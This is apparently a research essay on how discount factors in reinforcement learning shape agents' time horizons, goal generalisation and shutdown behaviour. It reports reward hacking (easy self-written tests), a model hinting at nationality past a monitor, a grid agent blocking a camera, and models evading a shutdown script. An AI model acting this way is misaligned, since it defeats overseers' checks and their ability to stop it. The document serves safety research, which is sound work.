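On long tasks, many useful steps help only much later. Reading the documentation at step 3 may prevent a mistake at step 40, and without discounting, the delay doesn't reduce the credit that reading gets. An agent trained on such tasks could learn a separate habit for each kind of task or a single habit of weighing later outcomes.

Suppose that in 5% of its attempts, the base model would take longer for a better result on any task. In another 20% it would do so only on code, and in the remaining 75% it rushes. Taking longer raises the success rate from 50% to 70%. If we train on code alone, the general habit and the code-only habit earn the same reward. The natural gradient would keep the ratio between them at one to four while the rushing disappears. The agent would then take its time when planning a trip in 20% of attempts, up from 5%, although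 no training task involved a trip. Under the plain gradient, the code-only habit would displace the general one because it is more common at the start.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) similarly treats a policy as a mixture of behaviours that training reweights by their reward on the training tasks. It also suggests that more capable models will more easily tell training tasks from the tasks people give them later. If so, habits that apply only to training tasks may become more common.

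Training on ten kinds of task favours a general habit over one that only helps with code. But ten narrow habits, one for each kind of task, would together earn as much reward as the general one. The argument for the general habit is that every task strengthens it, while each narrow habit gets only a tenth of the training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses this argument to explain why training might favour a single goal that applies in every context.

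Models do seem to use some of the same internal features across tasks. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) identifies features that contribute to the gains from reinforcement learning. Switching them off in trained models lowered performance on selected questions about logic and everyday physics, which the researchers hadn't used to find the features, and amplifying them in the base models raised it.

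The direction that Mráz and Shenk used to steer Qwen3-32B may be part of this machinery. They derived it from answers that mention time explicitly, and it distinguished short-term from long-term answers with 96% accuracy on new answers of that kind. It was 77% accurate on answers that don't mention time, such as containing the damage from a failure versus redesigning the system. If reinforcement learning moved a model along this direction, the model's choices might change in many areas. But these experiments don't show that training on long tasks moves a model along it.

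### Did office work change how a model codes?

The most informative recent test comes from the data company Surge AI. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a large open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web pages. Successful attempts usually took 30 to 40 turns. None of the tasks involved software engineering.

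The model rarely solved the tasks itself, so the researchers first trained it to imitate 3,000 good attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. They then used reinforcement learning, with one reward for each complete attempt, based mainly on the share of requirements met. An earlier version also rewarded unfinished attempts, but the model learned to do well on those rather than to finish, so they abandoned it.

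Mehta and colleagues then gave the original and trained models 731 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Runs that include a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Calls to look something up | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| Retrieved text already seen in the same run | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Lines of code added | 416 | 112 |

After training, the model looked up about as much information as before, but it repeated itself less and was almost twice as likely to test its work. Its score on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. So the model seems to have learned a habit of checking from long office tasks and carried it over to code.

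Mehta and colleagues didn't test the two stages separately, so the habit may have come from Kimi K2.6's examples instead of the reward. The reward also gave poor attempts some credit for effort, with up to 0.3 for making six tool calls and 0.05 each for finishing normally and using more than three different tools. That might have taught the model to do more work in general, though it didn't specifically reward testing. The researchers also did only one full training run, so chance could account for some of the gains.

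Even if the reward taught the model to check its work, the model had no smaller, sooner reward to give up when it ran a test.

*CrossEnv* (2026) trained agents on workflows of up to 14 tool calls and tested them on workflows of 16 to 18 and 24 to 28 calls. As training progressed, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters passed more checks on both sets, while a model with 1.7 billion got worse at the longer tasks late in training. Skill at short tasks can therefore help with longer ones, at least in large enough models.

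Transfer can also be uneven. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) found that training on individual short tasks helped with some unfamiliar longer tasks much more than with others. It concludes that the models learned task-specific behaviour, some of which transferred. Patience an agent learned from fixing bugs, for instance, might likewise carry over to cleaning up a spreadsheet but not to planning a trip.

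### What does reward strengthen?

An agent might carry over a habit but not the objective's trade-off between sooner and later rewards. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward changes how an agent thinks and acts but doesn't have to become what the agent wants.

In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to put it there, such as recognising trash, grabbing it and letting go over the can. The button plays no part in the robot's decisions, so training doesn't strengthen any tendency to press it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize it.

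Turner argues that training selects for seeking anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for seeking reward itself. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then seeking reward, the goal or red objects all score equally well. This is his reply to the objection that training should favor agents that want reward because they would get the most of it. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce creatures whose main aim is to do that.

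The same reasoning applies to γ = 1. When a coding agent succeeds after 20 steps, the update strengthens the reading, the editing and the decision to continue after a failed test. If rewards were all-or-nothing, the agent never had to choose between 0.6 now and 1 later, so training could not strengthen a preference for waiting. The agent may instead have learned something like "keep going until the tests pass". If someone then offers it a reward of 0.6 for a rough version, that habit might make it refuse, or might not apply at all.

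Turner's argument also weakens the reassuring assumption that an agent will care only about the episode because its reward comes only from the episode. A robot that wants trash in the can may still want it there a week after the episode ends.

Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods and says he hadn't analysed agents that start as language models. These agents often reason in words before they act. If one trained on coding tasks writes "it's worth taking longer to get this right" and then succeeds, the update makes that sentence more likely. The sentence isn't specific to coding, so this could be one way for a general attitude to delay to spread from a narrow set of tasks. A language model also has a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward more easily than in Turner's robot.

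### Does a goal end with the episode?

Carlsmith argues that a model's goals might outlast the episode because goals don't come with time limits by default. For example, a model that trains on maths problems with five minutes for each could learn the goal of solving the problem it was given, and that goal would not include the five-minute limit.

Training discourages such a goal only when pursuing it reduces reward. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the model calculates that the problem is more likely to be solved eventually if it spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to work on it. The model then fails the episode, and training makes this behaviour less likely.

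Training without discounting doesn't reward a policy for caring about what happens after the episode, but it does less to remove that concern than discounted training does. Suppose the coding agent spends five extra steps tidying the code for next month's work before it submits a fix. At γ = 0.95, those steps reduce the return from a success by 23%, so training discourages them. At γ = 1, they don't reduce the return unless they endanger the fix or use up the step limit.

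Even if the concern used no extra steps, it might not last. Redwood Research suggests that reasoning about long-term goals may atrophy if the model never uses it during training. The reward does not reinforce a goal that has no effect on what the model does in an episode.

Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make an agent somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode. An agent trained on month-long episodes would be used to thinking about distant consequences and better at predicting them. If pursuing a goal depends on many such habits, the agent would already have more of those that a longer-term goal requires.

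He also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about a month is more likely than one trained to care about five minutes to decide "whatever, I'll just optimize over the indefinite future". He says it isn't clear how to justify this. Simplicity doesn't obviously justify it, because "a month" isn't much more complicated than "five minutes". Having no time limit might be simpler than having one, but that would favour unlimited goals after short episodes as well as long ones.

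Training also can't penalise a model for ignoring consequences that come after training ends. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that companies might run reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most". His default prediction is that a model will learn to seek a high score within that period, not to plan for years.

The length of an episode is hard to pin down because, as Carlsmith points out, a model may learn a budget of tokens or clicks instead of a period of calendar time. A coding agent that learned to look 100 steps ahead in a fast simulated environment might later work on a project where each step takes a day because it has to wait for a colleague's reply. It would then be looking more than three months ahead, although its training episodes lasted an hour. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes goals beyond the episode more likely.

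Long-term goals could arise in other ways. A language model learns to imitate people, including people with ten-year plans, and could keep doing so after reinforcement learning. A model that cares only about today could still work toward a later result if someone offers to help it today in return.

Training might also lengthen a goal's time horizon because doing so raises the score. Suppose a model understands that it is in training and has a goal that differs from what the reward favours. If it cares about the future, it has a reason to score well now, so that training won't replace its goal. Carlsmith doubts that training would easily lengthen the horizon this way, since each update makes only a small change, and caring about the next hour instead of the next ten minutes might bring none of the benefit. He compares it to looking for a tiny change in the brain of someone who mostly wants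 to see their family that would make them care most about the far future.

Developers can test for some of these goals. They could let a model that collects gold coins choose between more coins in this episode and more coins over all time, then train it not to choose the latter. But a model that understands the test might take the immediate coins to protect its long-term goal.

### Learners with a discount factor of zero

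If an objective ignores everything after the current step, we would expect the trained policy to ignore it too. Carlsmith's daily choice between taking 1 point and giving 10 simplifies an experiment from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020). In the original, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self, with these rewards.

| Previous round | Cooperate now | Defect now |
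|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | +0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperation has the higher return if γ is above 0.5. The researchers set γ to 0, so defecting maximised the objective.

Agents that learned by a plain policy gradient almost always defected. The researchers then trained many agents side by side and added an outer selection loop. At regular intervals, this loop replaced the worst fifth of the agents with copies of the best fifth and slightly changed every agent's learning rate. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each agent's own updates still used γ = 0.

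The outer loop scored agents only by their reward in the last round of each interval, but that reward depended on the round before. An agent that cooperates with probability $p$ earns an average reward of $0.5p - 0.5$ per round, so more cooperative agents tended to score higher, and the outer loop copied them. This happened even when it selected agents after every round.

A different outer loop used a policy gradient to maximise total reward across rounds. It also produced cooperation, but only when the total included more than one round.

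Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, produced cooperation without any outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. If the agent had cooperated and defected equally often in the past, defecting would average a reward of 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the agent mostly repeats its last action, earning −0.5 for defecting again and 0 for cooperating again, so the two estimates can stay close together.

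Krueger and colleagues largely prevented cooperation by moving each agent to a different copy of the game after every round, so that another agent received the benefit of its cooperation. They still saw cooperation up to 20% of the time with ten agents and selection after every round.

They also built a simulated news service in which the articles a program recommends change what users like. The program learned to predict clicks. Adding the outer loop made its predictions more accurate but also made users' interests change faster and further. Moving the programs between copies of the environment didn't work well here.

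These results show that a policy can increase later rewards even if its own objective ignores them, but not that it cares about those rewards. In the policy-gradient version of the game, the whole policy was a single number, the probability of defecting, so it could not represent a plan or a goal. The agents' choices resulted from the way they learned, though someone who saw only those choices might infer a γ above 0.5.

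Language-model training also has outer loops, in which developers compare training runs, adjust settings and choose which version to release. If they choose the model whose customers are happiest after six months, they select for behaviour that has good results long after an episode ends. Carlsmith notes that this selection may be much weaker than the pressure from gradients, because a developer might choose among only a few versions.

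### Training each step separately

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately shortened the objective's horizon in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with rewards later in the episode, but MONA credits it only with its immediate reward, which is equivalent to γ = 0. That reward can still include an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

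The aim is to prevent exploits that take several steps to set up. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. It earned reward for correct tests and for a program that passed them, so it could cheat by writing correct tests that were very easy to pass.

The experiment ran ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA ten times each, with the same rewards. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote easy tests, and their programs scored well on those tests but badly on a separate set of thorough tests. Agents trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests but wrote better programs.

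In a second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it using only the rewritten version. In the made-up data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time, which gave the model an incentive to cheat. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Models trained in the ordinary way learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. They made better decisions than they could have without that information, and the monitor rarely caught them. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the application, these models' performance fell sharply. Models trained with MONA performed about as well as before the change, and close to the best possible without knowing the nationality.

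The objective's horizon clearly affected what these models learned to do. But neither exploit required giving up immediate reward, because writing an easy test earned about as much immediate reward as writing a thorough one, and an undetected hint didn't reduce the reward.

A third experiment did involve a real delay. In a small grid world, an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could collect 1 point quickly, or spend extra steps blocking the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for 2 points. With a horizon of one step, the agent didn't learn to block the camera. As Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the horizon, blocking became more likely.

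This agent had a table with a value for every situation in its one world, calculated directly from the objective. Its behaviour could follow the objective's horizon closely, but it had nothing to carry over to another task. The language models could have carried something over, but the researchers compared them on the kinds of task used in training. These experiments show that a longer horizon can change behaviour during training, but they don't show whether the change would transfer.

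Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that short-sighted training guarantees a short-sighted model. They point out that language models can write coherent paragraphs even though they are trained to predict one token at a time. A model might also pursue a long exploit because of the character its developers gave it, even if reinforcement learning never encouraged this.

The overseer's judgement can also bring back a longer horizon. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced that judgement with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision. Each step was still trained only on its own reward, but that reward now depended on what happened next, and the model again learned to hint at nationality.

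Developers may deliberately use this kind of reward to teach long-term goals. Carlsmith considers a company that wants an agent to maximise its profit over the next year. The company can't run many year-long episodes, so it might reward each day's work by how much reviewers expect that work to add to the year's profit. The agent could learn to care about profit long after an episode ends, or only about impressing the reviewers. The reviewers might also be unable to tell whether the plans they reward would do serious harm, so the company could end up with an agent that patiently pursues the wrong goal.

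## Does a policy's patience affect whether it resists shutdown?

Shutting an agent down prevents it from getting any later reward, so its reason to avoid shutdown should depend partly on how much it values later rewards. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 if it shuts down now and a reward of 2 if it keeps running for $n$ more steps. With discount factor $\gamma$, continuing has the higher value when $2\gamma^n > 1$. This holds for waits of up to 6 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$, 68 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 692 steps at $\gamma = 0.999$. Without discounting, continuing has the higher value for any $n$.

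The size of the rewards matters too. If shutdown gave a reward of 3, the agent would accept it at every γ. So to claim that patient agents tend to resist shutdown, we need some reason to think that continuing usually gives more reward.

### Do most goals favour staying on?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) offers such a reason. The paper studies policies that are optimal for some reward function in an environment with finitely many states. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, and the agent keeps collecting that state's reward.

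Suppose the agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and the states give rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per step. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards to the states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so in the other 18, an agent that maximises its average reward settles elsewhere. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if we shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting reward functions favour avoiding shutdown as favour entering it. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of alternatives. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

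Average reward doesn't depend on how long the agent takes to reach the state where it settles, which corresponds to the limit as γ approaches 1. A lower γ can weaken the tendency to avoid shutdown. Suppose each of the four states pays a random amount between 0 and 1, the three alternatives are $n$ steps further away than shutdown, and the agent earns nothing on the way. The chance that avoiding shutdown is optimal is then

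$$\tfrac{3}{4}\,\gamma^{n}.$$

For $n = 20$, this is 27% at γ = 0.95, 61% at γ = 0.99 and 74% at γ = 0.999. If the alternatives are as close as shutdown, it is 75% at any γ above 0. Patience therefore matters in this example only because the alternatives take longer to reach than shutdown.

The claim about resources has less support. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Their theorems concern power in a technical sense, roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent could seek this kind of power to benefit humanity or save the whales.

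### Counting the goals that fit training

A trained agent's goals depend on its training, so *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. It then places the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue, but can't return to any state it saw in training. The training data don't constrain the rewards in these new states, so we can swap those rewards and the goal will still fit the data.

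In this model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can visit some other states repeatedly. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping shutdown's reward with that of a state the agent can revisit often enough produces a goal that favours avoiding shutdown. With $n$ such states, at least $n$ out of every $n+1$ goals favour avoiding shutdown, so with nine states the share is at least 90%.

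The discounted number of visits must exceed 1, so whether the agent visits a state often enough depends on γ. If the agent first reaches a state at step 20 and can return every 20 steps, γ must be above about 0.965. As γ rises, more states meet this condition, and the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown can only grow.

We can predict an agent's behavior from a share of goals only if we assume that training is equally likely to produce each goal. Krakovna and Kramar list this among their simplifying assumptions. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the assumption is implausible for today's models, because they learn concepts that carry over to new situations. His example is a person who comes across an unattended albino snake. The person could steal it, kill it or scare children with it, but the number of bad options barely affects the chance that someone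 who has learned not to steal will walk away.

Thorstad also shows how easily the count can change. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and there are three alternatives outside it, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 75% of the possible reward assignments. The agent would then do best by entering Dreamland under most goals, although being there is hardly different from being switched off.

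This objection seems right. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it by acknowledging that designers try to choose good rewards, but they add that bad incentives may still be hard to avoid. Counting goals therefore gives little reason to expect any particular trained agent to resist shutdown, whatever its γ. Patience matters more if we already know that shutdown would frustrate the agent's goal.

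### What would a patient agent give up?

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent that wants to discover facts. It can either discover 50 facts at the first step and then be shut down, or spend the first step preventing the shutdown and discover 101 facts at the second. If it discounts by γ per step, it prevents the shutdown when $101\gamma > 50$, or γ above about 0.495. To prevent the shutdown, it would give up as many as 50 first-step facts at γ = 0.5, 90 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 1.

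Thornley's theorem is more general and doesn't assume any particular discount curve. Suppose the agent would rather carry on as normal than be shut down, and is patient enough to accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Then it must prefer taking the loss and continuing over being shut down without the loss. The more patient it is, the larger the loss it will accept. If the agent instead prefers shutdown, then by the same reasoning it will accept a loss to bring shutdown about.

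The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and complete. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

Thornley suggests using a time-discounted reward to train agents to be impatient, but he warns that this would make them less useful. Ma and colleagues' agents, for example, completed fewer tasks when trained at γ = 0.95. An agent with any patience will also give up something to control its shutdown, so the approach works only if people can make interference require a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

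Thorstad objects that this analysis leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An artificial agent might likewise prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop. The request could give the agent evidence that continuing would do harm, or the agent could care about doing what people ask.

That answer depends on what the agent cares about. If a coding agent's only goal is to make the tests pass, a request to stop gives it no reason to think passing them has become less valuable. Training could add an aversion to interfering with shutdown, but Thornley argues that the aversion might be too weak or might cover only the methods of interference that came up in training. A patient agent would also spend more effort looking for other methods. Thorstad replies that the agent needs this aversion only if it would otherwise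 ignore human wishes, even when continuing would cause a catastrophe. He accepts that some models already resist shutdown in ordinary tasks.

### Whose patience do these results describe?

In all three analyses, patience is part of how the agent itself ranks outcomes. Turner and colleagues study policies that are optimal at a given γ. Krakovna and Kramar let the learned reward differ from the training reward but use a single γ throughout, so they assume the agent acquires the training objective's time preference. Thornley models an agent that has already been trained, and his theorem doesn't depend on how the agent became patient.

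Training at γ = 1 therefore supports the premise of these arguments only if the policy has learned to value later outcomes as much as earlier ones. No published experiment appears to have tested whether language models learn this preference from such training.

A policy can also resist shutdown without being patient. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the researchers told the models that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 found a way to continue in 88% to 95% of runs.

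Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told the models that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. These instructions concerned priorities, not the value of later rewards. The models seem to have mostly been resolving a conflict between finishing the problems and allowing the shutdown, which doesn't require a general preference for larger, later rewards.

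### When the only reward comes at the end

A coding agent that gets a reward of 1 for a working fix and 0 for a failure has no ongoing rewards to protect. Krakovna and Kramar's argument relies on states that give reward repeatedly, so it doesn't apply to this objective. Once the agent has earned its reward, shutdown doesn't reduce its total reward.

If the agent is shut down before it finishes the fix, it gets 0, which is worse than any chance of success at every γ above 0. But if the agent gets credit for partial work, a steep enough discount can favour shutdown, because it makes keeping the 0.6 for the quick patch worth more than finishing the full repair.

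Discounting also limits how much effort the agent should put into avoiding a possible shutdown. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will shut the agent down before it finishes, and it can remove this risk by taking five extra steps. Taking them multiplies its expected return by $\gamma^5/0.9$, which is greater than 1 only if γ is above about 0.979. At γ = 1, the five steps would raise its expected return even if they removed only a 0.1% risk, provided that they didn't endanger the fix or exceed the step limit.

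The same applies to gathering resources. If wider access to a server raises the chance of success from 95% to 96%, spending 40 steps to get it is worthwhile only when γ is above about 0.9997. But resources are useful under this objective only until the episode ends, so a policy would have a reason to accumulate them indefinitely only if it had a goal that extended beyond the episode.

These calculations describe what the objective favours. Training will reinforce blocking a shutdown only if the policy faces possible shutdowns and sometimes tries to block them.

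### Training an agent to vary how long it runs

Thornley's preferred solution is to give up completeness by training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), where length means the time until shutdown. Such an agent prefers more coins to fewer if it will run for ten steps either way, but it has no preference between a ten-step run and a twenty-step run, so in practice it chooses between those two at random.

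Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use a reward function called DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories", to train this behaviour. The agent plays the same small game many times without remembering its earlier runs. The reward for collecting a coin of value $c$ in run $i$ is

$$r = \lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m}.$$

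Here $k$ is the number of available lengths, $a$ is how many times the agent has already chosen its current length, and $m$ is the most it could collect at that length. The number λ, which is between 0 and 1, discounts repetition instead of delay.

Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long one in its first four runs. In the fifth run, the best long trajectory earns $0.9^{2} = 0.81$ and the best short one earns $0.9^{-2} \approx 1.23$. Switching would earn more, but the agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as many coins as it can. Dividing by $m$ prevents a long run from earning extra reward just because it offers more coins.

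Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 others. In each grid, the agent could press a button to delay its shutdown. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collected, given the episode length it chose. Neutrality measures how random its choice of length was, and a score of 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21 between two lengths. The table gives test results for PPO and A2C, a related algorithm.

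| Training | Usefulness, PPO | Neutrality, PPO | Usefulness, A2C | Neutrality, A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

DReST made the agents' choice of length much more random. It also made them more useful on new grids, perhaps because random choices reduced overfitting. On the training grids, though, the PPO agents with the ordinary reward were more useful than those with DReST (0.947 against 0.886).

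Choosing lengths at random doesn't obviously stop an agent from resisting shutdown. Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between a short run and a long one won't give anything up to make either more likely. In one of Cullen and colleagues' prompts for language models, the agent will probably shut down early, and it collects 21 coins if it does and 46 if it shuts down late. It can make a late shutdown much more likely by influencing its overseer, but it then collects only 8 coins for an early shutdown and 30 for a late one. Influencing the overseer raises the expected total from 23.5 coins to 24.5 but gives fewer coins at either length, so an agent that satisfies POST and Thornley's other conditions would always decline to do it.

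A later post about the study, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, gives results for two language models that could give something up to influence their shutdown. DReST lowered the average probability that they did so from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are large drops, but both models are still far from reliably refusing to make this trade, as the theory predicts they would.

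### Why indifference to length isn't enough

An undiscounted objective that gives the 5-step fix and the 20-step fix the same reward does not by itself make an agent neutral between them, partly because equal rewards give it no reason to choose randomly. Training can settle on one of the two. Setting λ to 1 in the DReST formula makes the rewards equal in this way, and Cullen and colleagues found that values very close to 1 encourage neutrality only weakly.

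A tie is also easily broken. If an agent is indifferent between a short run and a long run, each worth two coins, adding a third coin to the long run makes the agent prefer it and gives the agent a reason to delay shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST would still choose between the two runs at random. Cullen and colleagues' ordinary agents had no reason to prefer long runs for their own sake, but in a typical grid where delaying shutdown gave access to a more valuable coin, they almost always pressed the button to delay it.

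Thorstad calls the reward lost to this neutrality a "safety tax". If a short run offers 2 coins and a long one offers 100, an agent that chooses each half the time averages 51 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss, but they note that Thornley's argument requires only some randomness, not an even split. An agent that chose the long run 90% of the time would average about 90 coins, although the DReST reward as designed favours an even split. Thornley also argues that the loss would be smaller outside such simple games, where an agent usually can't choose exactly how long it will run. A neutral agent would still prepare for a long run because it might get one, much as people save for old age without knowing how long they will live.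 Cullen and colleagues plan to test whether trained agents behave this way.
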